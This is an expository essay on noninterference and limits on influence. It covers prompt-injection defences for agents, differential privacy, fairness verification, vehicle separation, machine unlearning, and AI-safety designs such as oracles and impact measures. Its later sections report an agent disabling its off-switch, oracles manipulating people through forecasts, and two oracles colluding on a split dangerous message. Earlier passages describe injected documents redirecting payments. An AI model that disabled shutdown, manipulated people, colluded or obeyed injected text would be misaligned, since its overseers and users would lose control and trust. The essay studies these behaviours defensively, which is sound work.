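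Their remedy authenticates each of the user's messages on arrival and derives permissions only from those messages, while the agent continues to read the summary. No attack succeeded against it in 40 runs, and it also withstood eight adaptive attacks, all by the same team.

### Labels, requests and documents

The proofs about agents assume the labels are correct. LLMbda treats any data without a label as trusted and public, so if a programmer forgets to label incoming email, a stranger's message has the same authority as the payroll officer's. Narisetty and colleagues report that a missing label has the same effect in the deployed form of FIDES. The LLMbda proof also treats every data source as part of the program, so it doesn't cover the case where a real mail server puts a stranger's message in a trusted folder. The payment tool also has to check its payee, and if its author leaves out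 that check, nothing acts on the labels even when they are correct.

Secrecy labels have a similar weak point where somebody must decide what to release. Shim and colleagues built FlowSeal, which labels private records by owner and intercepts every attempt to write or share. A language model then compares the proposed output with the protected records and judges whether it reveals them. In their own tests, at most 3.3% of private items leaked, but the tests excluded prompt injection, and no proof covers the model's judgement. They also showed that this judgement can be hard, because an agent without FlowSeal, asked to clean up a list of real and invented records, can reveal which are real by refusing to delete them.

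The user's request is also a trusted input. Designers assume it contains only what the user wants, which is false if the officer pastes in a paragraph from a stranger's email. Fei and colleagues' authentication prevents a summary from being mistaken for the user's words, but it treats pasted text as the user's own.

The hardest case is a request that leaves a decision to a document, as in the two successful attacks on Randori. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that has to judge a document from its text alone. Let *p*_L be the probability that it accepts a payee from a legitimate record and *p*_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's record. Then

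*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A),

where P_L and P_A are the distributions of everything the system reads when the record is legitimate and when it is forged. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If a thief can write invoices that look exactly like real ones, the distance is 0, and the system must accept forged invoices as often as genuine ones. A better model can't help in that case, because the text contains nothing to distinguish them.

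The system can do better only with evidence about who wrote the document. For example, the payroll firm could have employees log in to submit expense claims instead of emailing them. A thief would then need Ada's password to make a claim in her name.

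## Which other requirements reduce to an absence of influence?

The payroll firm has now used the same kind of argument against leaks and against theft. The argument works for any consequence requirement that meets two conditions:

- The requirement forbids one thing to affect another, or limits how much it may.
- The system is the only path from the first thing to the second.

If both conditions hold, then by the bridging argument, a proof that the system blocks the influence also proves that it meets the requirement. The requirement that the clerk not learn salaries from the labels satisfies both conditions. The requirement that Ada's pay arrive on time fails the first, since a program can ignore every outsider and still pay late. Researchers have treated four other requirements similarly: the privacy of people in a survey, fairness in lending, the safety of shared computers in vehicles,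 and the removal of data from a trained model.

### Differential privacy

Suppose a medical researcher asks 1,000 people, including Ada, whether they smoke, and publishes the share who do. Ada wants to be no worse off for answering.

Strict noninterference would protect a respondent to a smoking survey but make the survey useless. If no single answer could affect the published figure, then changing every answer, one at a time, would not affect it either, so the figure would be the same whether everyone smoked or no one did.

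Publishing only exact totals doesn't protect Ada. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) describes an attack that combines two questions, which here would be "How many people in the survey smoke?" and "How many people not named Ada smoke?" The answers differ by one if Ada smokes and are otherwise equal.

Differential privacy allows each answer a small effect. Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, call two databases neighbours if they have the same size and differ in one person's record. A randomised program *M* is *ε-differentially private* if, for all neighbours *D* and *D′* and every set *S* of possible outputs,

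P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*).

The condition also holds with *D* and *D′* swapped, so changing one record can't raise or lower any probability by more than a factor of *e*^ε. If ε is 0, the factor is 1 and the condition is noninterference. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.105.

The researcher can meet the condition by adding random noise to the result. One answer can change the share of smokers by at most 1/1,000, so noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/(1,000 × ε) is enough. With ε at 0.1, the published share is off by one percentage point on average. A survey of 100 people would need ten times as much noise.

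### The effect of taking part

Let *c* be the size of any consequence for Ada, measured as a non-negative number, such as the cost of a higher insurance premium. For a single event, *c* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If Ada declines to take part, the program uses a dummy record in place of hers.

The proof needs one assumption about the world: for any given output, the expected size of *c* is the same whether or not Ada took part. Call that expected size *f*(*o*) for output *o*. Then

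E[*c* | Ada takes part] = Σ_*o* P(*o* | Ada takes part) *f*(*o*)

≤ Σ_*o* *e*^ε P(*o* | Ada declines) *f*(*o*) = *e*^ε E[*c* | Ada declines].

The inequality applies differential privacy to each output separately. It requires *f*(*o*) to be non-negative, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse it. Swapping the two cases shows that taking part can't reduce the expected size by more than a factor of *e*^ε either.

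Suppose Ada has a 1% chance of losing her insurance if she declines to take part. With ε at 0.1, taking part can raise that chance to at most 1.105%. Hsu and colleagues point out that the probabilities of likely events can change more in absolute terms. For example, a 50% chance could rise to 55.3%.

The values of ε add up over several studies. Ten surveys at 0.1 have a combined ε of 1, which could raise the 1% chance to 2.7%. Hsu and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated their algorithms with ε from 0.01 to 7, often without explaining the choice. At 7 the factor is about 1,097, so the bound on a 1% risk exceeds 100% and gives no protection.

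The proof doesn't depend on what Ada fears. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) expresses the same guarantee as a bound that holds for every non-negative utility function. Hsu and colleagues use the bound to calculate how much a study should pay its participants. If Ada expects privacy losses of 100 even when she declines, taking part adds at most 10.52, so any payment above that leaves her better off. They found that a differentially private study can cost less than an unprotected one. It needs more participants to make up for the noise, but each of them faces less risk and can accept a smaller payment.

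The assumption fails if taking part can affect Ada in some way other than through the published figure. For example, she could be harmed if a colleague sees her at the researcher's office and tells her insurer. Hsu and colleagues exclude such events from the guarantee and suggest that the law might determine which events a study is responsible for.

### The smoker's premium

A study can harm a person even if it protects their record perfectly. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and her insurer raises her premium. The insurer would have raised it even if she had stayed out of the study, because her one record makes almost no difference to the finding.

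Differential privacy compares a study that includes Mary with the same study without her, not with no study at all. Dwork considers this the right comparison because a medical study exists to reach conclusions, and Mary may also benefit from them by giving up smoking. But the insurer may learn more about Mary from those conclusions, so someone who requires that insurers not learn about her health needs a different property.

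In *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, Tschantz and colleagues explain the guarantee in the language of medical trials. The *relative risk* of an outcome is its probability with a treatment divided by its probability without it. If the treatment is to overwrite one record in the database, differential privacy limits the relative risk of every output to *e*^ε:

P(*o* | do(record = *d*)) / P(*o* | do(record = *d′*)) ≤ *e*^ε.

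Here *do* means that somebody sets the record to that value, as in Pearl's test for causes.

The mother in the earlier survey example has a condition that can affect two records, so with ε at 0.1 the limit for her is *e*^0.2, or about 1.22. A 1% risk could then rise to 1.22%.

Tschantz and colleagues also show why the condition must cover databases that never occur. Suppose a database has two records, each 0, 1 or 2, but nobody in the population has the value 2. A program outputs 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin, except that it always outputs 0 when both records are 2. An experimenter who draws people from this population and overwrites one record will never produce two 2s, and so will find no effect. The program still violates differential privacy, because changing one record from 1 to 2 when the other is 2 reduces the probability of outputting 1 from one half to zero.

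### Decisions that ignore a protected attribute

Laws often forbid lenders and employers to treat people differently because of attributes such as gender, race or religion. Teuber and Beckert (2023), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, treat the protected attribute as if it were a secret. Let *P*(*g*, *u*) be a program's decision for someone with protected attribute *g* and other details *u*. They require that, for all *g*₁, *g*₂ and *u*,

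*P*(*g*₁, *u*) = *P*(*g*₂, *u*).

This is noninterference, and it supports a promise to each applicant that the decision would have been the same if the form had given a different gender and nothing else had changed.

Existing tools for finding leaks can therefore check for this kind of discrimination. Teuber and Beckert applied one, Joana, to the Java program that the German government provides for calculating wage tax. The program takes the employee's religion as an input because it also calculates church tax, so a mistake could let religion affect the wage tax. It has about 1,500 lines and 35 inputs, 21 of which can be any integer, so nobody could test every case. Joana proved automatically that religion had no effect on the wage tax in the versions for 2015 to 2023.

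Comparing approval rates is a weaker check. Suppose a bank gives men only small loans and women only large ones, and half the applicants of each gender ask for a small loan while the rest ask for a large one. The bank approves 50% of each group, but changing the gender on any application reverses the decision. Noninterference guarantees equal approval rates if the protected attribute is statistically independent of the other details in the application.

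Exceptions are easy to get wrong. Teuber and Beckert first proposed that auditors sort applicants into approved categories, and that the program treat people within a category alike if they differ only by group. They claimed that approval rates would then be equal across groups within each category, but withdrew the claim after Marco Favier found a counterexample. In his example, a category contains only people from group A with good credit and people from group B with bad credit. A program can accept all the As and reject all the Bs without breaking the rule, because the rule only requires equal treatment for people with the same credit, and no A in the category has the same credit as any B.

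### Certifying neural networks

A neural network makes decisions using numerical weights, so checking it requires different methods from checking ordinary code. In *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019) wrote that an earlier method, which gave definite guarantees for other fairness criteria, had scaled only to networks with two hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron in the networks they studied either passes on a positive value or outputs zero, so a network with four hidden neurons has up to 16 patterns of active and inactive neurons, and one with 50 has up to about 10¹⁵.

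Their tool, Libra, reduces the number of patterns by dividing up the possible inputs. Their example is a small network that decides on credit from the amount requested and the applicant's age, where age is the protected attribute. The tool works in three steps:

1. It splits the range of amounts, but not ages, until few neurons in each part could be either active or inactive.
2. It works backwards from "approve" and from "deny" to find which inputs lead to each decision.
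3. It looks for amounts at which some ages lead to approval and others to denial.

With both inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1, Libra proved that age made no difference for amounts up to 0.5. It found discrimination for amounts between 0.54 and 0.75, which is 21% of all possible inputs. It left amounts above 0.75 unanalysed because analysing them would have exceeded the limit on effort. The result shows where the guarantee holds, and users can extend the analysis by allowing more computing time.

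*FairQuant* (2024) tested Fairify, a later tool that tries to prove a network fair or find an unfair pair of inputs, and found that it could certify only networks of up to 100 neurons. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) replaced ordinary neurons with logic gates to make the proof easier. All the fairness checks for two such models took under ten seconds, but in most cases the guarantee covered only decisions made above a minimum level of confidence.

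A proof about particular applicants is easier to produce but guarantees less. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) distinguishes *local* fairness, which often covers only inputs near the ones tested, from *global* fairness, which covers all possible inputs. Only global fairness supports a guarantee for every future applicant. Because verification alone doesn't make an unfair network fairer, the paper also addresses how the network is trained.

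### Attributes that affect other inputs

A lender could satisfy the definition without any proof by leaving gender and race off the form, because a network can't use an input it never receives. But the network may still receive a proxy for race, such as the postcode in Urban and colleagues' example. The assumption about paths then fails, because race affects where people live and the postcode carries that effect into the decision.

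Urban and colleagues let the user mark the postcode as protected too. Teuber and Beckert go further by including a model of how the attributes affect one another. They add the model's equations to the program and check the combination, so that changing someone's gender also changes everything that depends on it.

In their invented example, a car insurer wants to charge aggressive drivers more but can observe only gender and engine power. Engine power depends on both aggressiveness and gender, while the risk of an accident depends only on aggressiveness. Teuber and Beckert compare two rules:

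| What the insurer uses | Drivers whose charge would change with their gender |
|---|---|
| engine power only | 36% |
| engine power and gender | 0% |

The rule that ignores gender is unfair, because two equally aggressive drivers of different genders have different engines. The other rule is fair because it uses gender to subtract that difference. Under the first definition, the rule that ignores gender is fair and the one that uses it is unfair, since only the latter changes its answer when someone edits the gender on the form.

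Somebody also has to decide which influences are legitimate. In another of their examples, a loan program uses only a credit score. The score depends partly on the applicant's postcode, which depends on age. On their scale, where 0 means that age never matters, the program scores 0.27. If the auditor decides that a postcode is a fair reason for a different decision, perhaps because the house is security for the loan, the same program scores 0. The proof can't show whether the auditor is right about the postcode, or whether the equations describe real people.

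### Functions that share a processor

A car's music player and its brakes may run on the same processor. The manufacturer wants to be sure that a fault in the music player can't stop the brakes from working. Aircraft engineers call this separation *partitioning*. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, calls it *freedom from interference* and defines it as the absence of failures that spread from one element to another and could violate a safety requirement. This requirement resembles integrity noninterference, with the music player as the untrusted input and the brake signal as the trusted output.

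Rushby (1982), in *Proof of Separability*, set out a way to prove such separation for users who share a computer. Each user's software should behave as it would on a private machine. His first definition required everything a user sees to depend only on that user's own input. He then weakened it twice, because the simple kernels he had in mind couldn't meet it:

- **Delays.** He removed repeated values from the outputs before comparing them, so that 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 counts as 1, 2, 3.
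- **Stoppages.** He treated two sequences of outputs as equivalent if the shorter one matches the beginning of the longer one.

Both changes matter for a car. Suppose the driver presses the pedal, and an engineer records the brake signal at five successive moments:

| What the music player does | Brake signal | After removing repeats |
|---|---|---|
| runs normally | off, on, on, on, on | off, on |
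| takes up the processor for too long | off, off, off, off, on | off, on |
| crashes the whole machine | off, off, off, off, off | off |

Rushby's final definition treats all three as equivalent. He was protecting secrets, and he regarded delays and denial of service as security flaws that other techniques should handle. For brakes, delays and denial of service are the main danger, so an engineer has to go back to the first definition and record when each output appears.

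The engineer can then relax the definition by allowing a limited delay instead. Suppose the brakes must respond within 10 milliseconds and normally take 4. If the music player can delay them by at most 1 millisecond, through a shared cache for example, they still respond in time. A Trojan horse could use the same delay to send secrets, so a limit that is enough for safety may not be enough for secrecy. Fixed turns on the processor, like those in seL4, help keep the delay within a known limit, but the engineer also has to add up the delays from shared memory and devices.

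This argument holds only if the two functions affect each other solely through the parts of the computer that the engineer has modelled. If the music player can overload the power supply and shut down the brakes, the proof about the processor doesn't apply. Separation also doesn't ensure that the brakes work, because a programming error in the brake software can cause a crash even if the music player has no effect on that software.

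### Machine unlearning

Suppose a company has trained a language model on documents that include a letter about Ada's salary, and Ada asks the company to remove the letter. Deleting it from the company's files doesn't change the model, because training has already adjusted the weights. *Machine unlearning* is the attempt to change the model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the letter.

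Let *D* be the training data, *F* the part to forget and *A* the training procedure, which is usually random. An unlearning procedure *U* takes the trained model and *F* and produces a new model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) defines *exact unlearning* by comparison with a model retrained without *F*. In symbols, for every set *S* of possible models,

P(*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) ∈ *S*) = P(*A*(*D* without *F*) ∈ *S*).

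If this holds, and the letter could affect the world only through the model, then nothing that happens after the unlearning depends on whether the company trained on the letter.

Retraining from the beginning satisfies the definition but takes as much computation as the original training. SISA reduces the computation by dividing the training data into parts and saving intermediate versions of the model. If the letter is in one of ten equal parts, the company has to repeat at most about a tenth of the training. The survey still calls exact unlearning computationally infeasible for large language models, and SISA's overhead prohibitive at that scale. *Approximate unlearning* allows the two distributions to differ by a limited amount, usually a factor of *e*^ε plus a small allowance δ. This limit has the same form as the one in differential privacy, which restricts a record's effect in advance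 instead of removing it later.

Researchers often have no proof of even the approximate version for a language model, so they test the model's answers. Recent work gives reasons to distrust the usual tests. The survey *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a model can appear to have forgotten something and still reveal it when a user rephrases the question or asks the model to play a role. It distinguishes deleting knowledge from suppressing it, which leaves the knowledge in the model but makes it harder to bring out. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) looks for suppressed knowledge by giving models hints and by retraining them on data similar or related to what they were supposed to forget.

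Tests can also miss damage to a model's other knowledge. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) points out that benchmarks check this knowledge by asking about subjects far from the target, so a model could lose harmless facts closely related to the target without anyone noticing. That loss also violates the definition, because a model trained without the letter would still have those facts.

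The definition makes some of these tests harder to interpret. If the altered model reveals Ada's salary, unlearning has failed only if a model trained without the letter would have been less likely to reveal it, since another document might contain the same figure. Any model can also learn a fact from new training, so if the fact returns after further training, this shows a remaining influence only if the altered model learns it more easily than a model that never saw the letter. Testers therefore need to train a model without the letter for comparison, but unlearning was meant to avoid that retraining. They can do it for small models, but good results on a small model don't prove that the same method works on a large one.

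Even exact unlearning doesn't guarantee that Ada's salary can't be recovered from the model. It also doesn't remove the letter's contents from answers people have already saved, or from other models trained on those answers.

### Comparison of the four cases

| Case | Property of the system | Promise about the world | Assumption needed | Not promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| differential privacy | changing one record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most *e*^ε | taking part changes the expected size of any non-negative consequence by at most the same factor | taking part affects the person only through the output | protection from the study's conclusions |
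| fairness | changing the protected attribute never changes the decision | nobody gets a different decision because of that attribute | the attribute doesn't affect the other inputs, or the auditor has modelled how it does | equal accuracy or equal outcomes for each group |
| separation in vehicles | the less critical function can't change the critical one's outputs, or delay them beyond a limit | a fault in one can't make the other fail | the two share nothing outside the model, such as an overloaded power supply | a critical function that works correctly |
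| unlearning | the altered model has the same distribution as one trained without the data | later events don't depend on the model's having seen the data | the data has no other route into the world, such as saved answers | a model that doesn't know the fact from elsewhere |

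## When does a limit on influence fail to limit harm?

Suppose the payroll firm buys an AI system to advise it on pay but doesn't fully trust it. The firm can't require that the advice have no influence, because advice that changes nothing is useless. It could instead restrict the system to a few possible messages, hoping that a system with little influence can do only a little harm. Whether this works depends on facts about the world that noninterference doesn't depend on.

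### The N-message bound

Suppose the system sends exactly one of *N* messages and can't affect the world in any other way. Let *b*(*m*) be the probability of some bad event if it sends message *m*. If someone drew the message uniformly at random, the probability of the event would be the average,

*b̄* = (*b*(*m*₁) + *b*(*m*₂) + … + *b*(*m*_N)) / *N*.

The sum in brackets is *N* × *b̄*. None of its terms is negative, so no single term can exceed the sum:

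max_*m* *b*(*m*) ≤ *N* × *b̄*.

The worst message is therefore at most *N* times as dangerous as a random one. The bound also holds if the system knows more than its users and picks its message to suit the situation, because it holds in each situation and so also on average. A program's capacity likewise limits an attacker's gain to a multiple of a baseline.

Suppose the system picks one of 1,024 standard pay scales, and a scale drawn at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of bankrupting the firm. Then even a malicious system has at most a 1,024-in-a-million chance of bankrupting it, or about 0.1%.

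Suppose the system sends a single bit, "pay" or "don't pay", about a transfer to a thief's account. A random answer pays the thief half the time, so the bound is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which rules out nothing. Even with two possible messages, the fewest that allow any choice, the system can cause the theft every time by sending "pay".

The two cases differ in their baselines, and an engineer can't find a baseline by examining the system. The bound also weakens quickly as messages get longer. Two ten-bit answers allow 1,048,576 combinations, so if the baseline is one in a million, the bound exceeds 100%. A language model that writes 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies.

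### Information and control

Another way to limit a system is to restrict the information it has. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proved a limit on what a controller can do with its information. They measure uncertainty about the controlled system's state by its Shannon entropy, in bits. An *open-loop* controller acts without observing the state, while a *closed-loop* controller observes it first.

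Let *X* be the starting state and *C* the controller's choice of action. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *C*) is the number of bits that the choice reveals, on average, about the state. The theorem is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + *I*(*X*; *C*),

where ΔH_closed is the entropy that the closed-loop controller removes, and ΔH_open is the most that any open-loop controller could remove from any starting distribution.

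Their simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, with a controller that can either flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller can't make either position more likely. If it looks, it can always set the switch to 0, so one bit of information removes one bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it gathers only 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of entropy.

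The proof treats a closed-loop controller as a collection of open-loop ones. Once the controller chooses an action, that action applies to every state that could have led to the choice and can reduce the remaining uncertainty by at most ΔH_open. Averaging this bound over the choices gives the theorem.

A little information can still have a large effect. Suppose a machine erases a million random bits when someone enters the right 50-bit code. A controller without the code removes about a billionth of a bit on average, while one with it removes a million bits. The theorem still holds because ΔH_open is the maximum over all starting distributions, including those in which the code is always the same and an open-loop controller can enter it. The bound is therefore a million plus 50 bits.

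Entropy also doesn't measure harm. The controller that always leaves the switch at 0 could instead always leave it at 1, and the entropy would still be zero, even if 1 meant that a car's brakes were off. Some harmful acts, such as shuffling the firm's records, increase entropy, and others, such as setting fire to the building, require no information about its contents. Touchette and Lloyd observed in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* that control requires the ability to limit entropy but also takes more than that.

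According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to convex cost functions. A cost function can represent harm, but someone has to decide how bad each outcome is.

### Oracles with few possible answers

An *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets the highest possible reward for escaping, and could give at least one answer that would eventually lead to its release.

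The *low-bandwidth oracle* must choose from a list of answers that its designers know, or strongly suspect, to be safe. The designers might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. The oracle must also be built to maximize only the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous in combination.

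Two oracles can cause the same problem when each gives half of an answer. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each half would come from a safe list of 32 messages, but nobody would have checked the 1,024 combinations, and the oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this arrangement safe only if the designers can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

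An engineer can check that the system outputs only answers from the list by examining the system alone, subject to the usual worries about side channels. Whether the answers are safe depends on who reads them and what they asked. "Yes" is a harmless answer to most questions, but not if the officer has asked whether to pay the thief.

### Answers that nobody reads

Some predictions come true because people believe them. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with an invented company whose profit would be 6 if nobody published a forecast. Publishing a forecast *p* changes the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × *p*. A forecast of 6 is therefore wrong, because it leads to a profit of 7.8. The only accurate forecast is 10.5, which leads to a profit of 10.5. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would learn to forecast 10.5, and a more capable one might find forecasts that manipulate people in worse ways.

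Their *counterfactual oracle* gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. With some small probability, an automatic system hides the answer, waits to see what happens and scores the prediction. Otherwise the oracle gets nothing and is off before anyone reads the answer. If *F* is the quantity to predict, *o* the answer, and *E* the event that the system hides it, the reward can be

−(*F* − *o*)² if *E* happens, and 0 otherwise.

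A hidden answer can't affect *F*, so the best answer is the average value of *F* when nobody sees a forecast, which is 6 for this company. In an experiment with 26 such companies, a small neural network learned to predict the profits without error when its forecasts stayed hidden. Its published forecasts were still wrong because publishing them changed the profits.

In effect, this is noninterference between the answer and the quantity used to score it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this with a diagram of two worlds, the actual one and one in which nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the second, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the system hides answers only in the imaginary world it uses for planning.

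The design removes a reason to manipulate people, but it doesn't limit the effects of publishing the answer. Suppose the firm asks how many employees will resign this year, and the oracle correctly predicts that 40 will resign if nobody sees the forecast. If the firm publishes that number, more employees may become worried and leave. The firm may also want some forecasts to change the outcome, such as a warning of a danger it can prevent.

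The guarantee about incentives holds only if nobody can manipulate the automatic scorer and, when the system hides one oracle's answer, nobody puts the same question to a second oracle. If someone did, the first oracle could try to predict what people will do after reading the second one's answer. Several firms that each run an oracle could create this problem by accident if they hide answers at different times.

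Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, pointed out that hiding an answer amounts to selecting that question for training. He argued that this solves some safety problems and leaves others. The online discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* suggests that an oracle might also pursue rewards on later questions, and questions why designers should assume they can shut it down when it needs time to think and train. The reward rule in the training code doesn't settle what the trained system will pursue. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, found that the design can also work without a reward, using a system that simply predicts the next item in a sequence.

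### Impact measures

Other researchers let a system act but penalise it for changing too much. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) measures change by what the agent could still achieve afterwards. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, which it doesn't pursue. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the best score it could get on goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, with later rewards counting for less. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

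penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

Suppose the payroll firm asks an agent to free some disk space, and the extra goals are to reprint old payslips and to calculate next month's pay:

| Action | Best score for reprinting | Best score for calculating | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| delete temporary files | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| delete the payslip archive | 0 | 6 | 10 |
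| take over the administrator's account | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| email all the salaries to the clerk | 10 | 6 | 0 |

The penalty counts gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve things, which discourages it from acquiring power. In the 2019 tests, an agent with the full penalty did the right thing in all five small simulated tasks. A version penalized only for losses disabled its off-switch, because avoiding shutdown didn't reduce its ability to achieve anything.

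A limit on influence can also fail if it compares the agent's actions with the wrong version of doing nothing. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to compare the world with one in which the agent had never acted. An agent with that baseline may undo its own useful work to make the world more like the one without it, and the version of the penalty that used this baseline failed the test for this behavior. *Low impact agency* (2023) describes the alternative of comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

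Choosing the extra goals may be easier than it looks. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a single randomly generated goal, and its agent completed its tasks while avoiding many side effects. But the penalty can miss harms like the one in the last row of the table, where emailing the salaries does irreversible harm without changing what the agent can achieve on either goal. A designer could add a goal that depends on the clerk's ignorance, but would have to think of that harm in advance.

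The agent's code alone is not enough to calculate the penalty, because each *Q*ᵢ depends on how the world responds to the agent's actions. In the method described in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the designer must also supply the extra goals and specify which action counts as doing nothing. An engineer can check that the agent subtracts the penalty correctly, but an agent with a wrong model of the disk might still calculate a penalty of zero for deleting the archive.

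### Incentives to influence something

A designer may care more about whether a system has a reason to change one particular thing than about how much it changes overall. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) studies this with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows connect a system's decision, the variables it may affect and its reward.

One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and gets a reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks:

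posts → opinions → clicks

The system might earn more clicks by making the user more emotional and so easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if, under every optimal policy, the decision's effect on that variable, taken separately from its other effects, changes the expected reward. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path of arrows from the decision through the variable to the reward.

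The designer can remove the path by rewarding the system for predicted clicks, using a separate model of the user's original opinions. But the arrow from posts to opinions remains, so the system could still make users more extreme as a side effect of choosing posts for other reasons. Everitt and colleagues state that their definition doesn't cover side effects. Removing the arrow from posts to opinions would protect opinions whatever the system's goals were. As *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) notes, an agent can't cause an outcome, intentionally or otherwise, if no path leads from its decision to that outcome. A recommender that people read can't meet this stronger condition, which requires it to have no influence on their opinions.

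An engineer can often check part of the diagram by inspecting the system, such as which data the reward is calculated from, but the other arrows are claims about the world. If the model of the user's "original" opinions learned from clicks made after the system had already changed them, the system's influence on those opinions can affect its reward again. The criterion also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is.

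Less influence is not always better. Everitt and colleagues also define a *response incentive*, which exists if every optimal policy responds to changes in a variable. Designers would want to rule out a response incentive for an applicant's race, but might want one for a shutdown button.

### Limits, benefits and the level of harm

The bridging argument works for secrecy because secrecy only compares one case with another. Other requirements concern what happens in each case.

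Suppose the firm requires that its bank account never be overdrawn, whatever the cause. A payroll program with no influence on the account satisfies every limit on influence, but high rent can still overdraw the account. Keeping a quantity within limits may even require more influence, as when a program moves money in from savings. A limit on influence helps only when combined with facts about everything else. If the account holds 10,000 and the program can pay out at most 2,000, the account will not be overdrawn as long as other payments total no more than 8,000.

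A limit on influence can't ensure that something good happens, such as Ada getting paid, because a program that does nothing satisfies the limit. We must also show that the program acts and that the world responds as intended, for instance that the bank carries out the transfer.

### Required information release

Sometimes a good outcome requires a particular person to learn something. Drug companies in many countries must report all their trial results to a regulator, including the bad ones. Chong (2012), in *Required Information Release*, examined what a program must do to meet such an obligation. In his main example, a shop's program reads a customer's card number and must reveal its last four digits on the receipt.

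A program has to violate noninterference for the customer to learn the card's last four digits from the receipt, but a violation isn't enough. One of Chong's programs prints 0 if the digits are below 5,000 and 1 otherwise, so the receipt depends on the card but doesn't identify the digits. Another contains a command that prints the right digits, but it also prints every other number from 0 to 9,999, in order. The receipt is the same for every card, so the program satisfies noninterference and the customer learns nothing. A third encodes the digits so that recovering them requires factoring a very large number, which means a perfect reasoner would know them but no customer would.

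Chong therefore requires the designer to state both what the recipient should learn and a simple way to learn it, such as "read the second line". He defines two versions:

- *Weak required release* holds if, whenever the recipient has enough output to follow the instructions, the result is correct.
- *Strong required release* also requires that enough output always arrive eventually.

A program that prints nothing satisfies the weak version. A program that gets stuck before printing whenever the card number ends in 0 also satisfies the weak version, but it fails the strong version because it gets stuck. Unlike noninterference, both versions are properties of single runs.

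Chong combines required release with delimited release to set a minimum and a maximum on what a program reveals. For the receipt, the minimum and maximum can both be the last four digits. His type system checks the maximum and the weak version of the minimum.

A limit on influence can set only a maximum. Like the maximum, the minimum is a property of the artifact and implies nothing about the world without further assumptions. The printer must work, and the customer must receive the receipt and read it.

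### What users do with an answer

Suppose two users ask a language model which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. One wants to avoid an accident and the other wants to hurt someone, and both receive the same answer. The firm that runs the model doesn't want anyone to use its answers to hurt people.

The bridging argument holds no matter how people respond to an output, but this requirement is about how they respond. The chance that an answer leads to a poisoning depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they have at home.

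The firm could remove the model's influence by refusing to answer, but then the careful user gets no warning. It could also limit the model to a short list of replies, and the N-message bound would apply if the firm knew how often a random reply from the list would lead to a poisoning. The firm has to study the model's users to estimate that.
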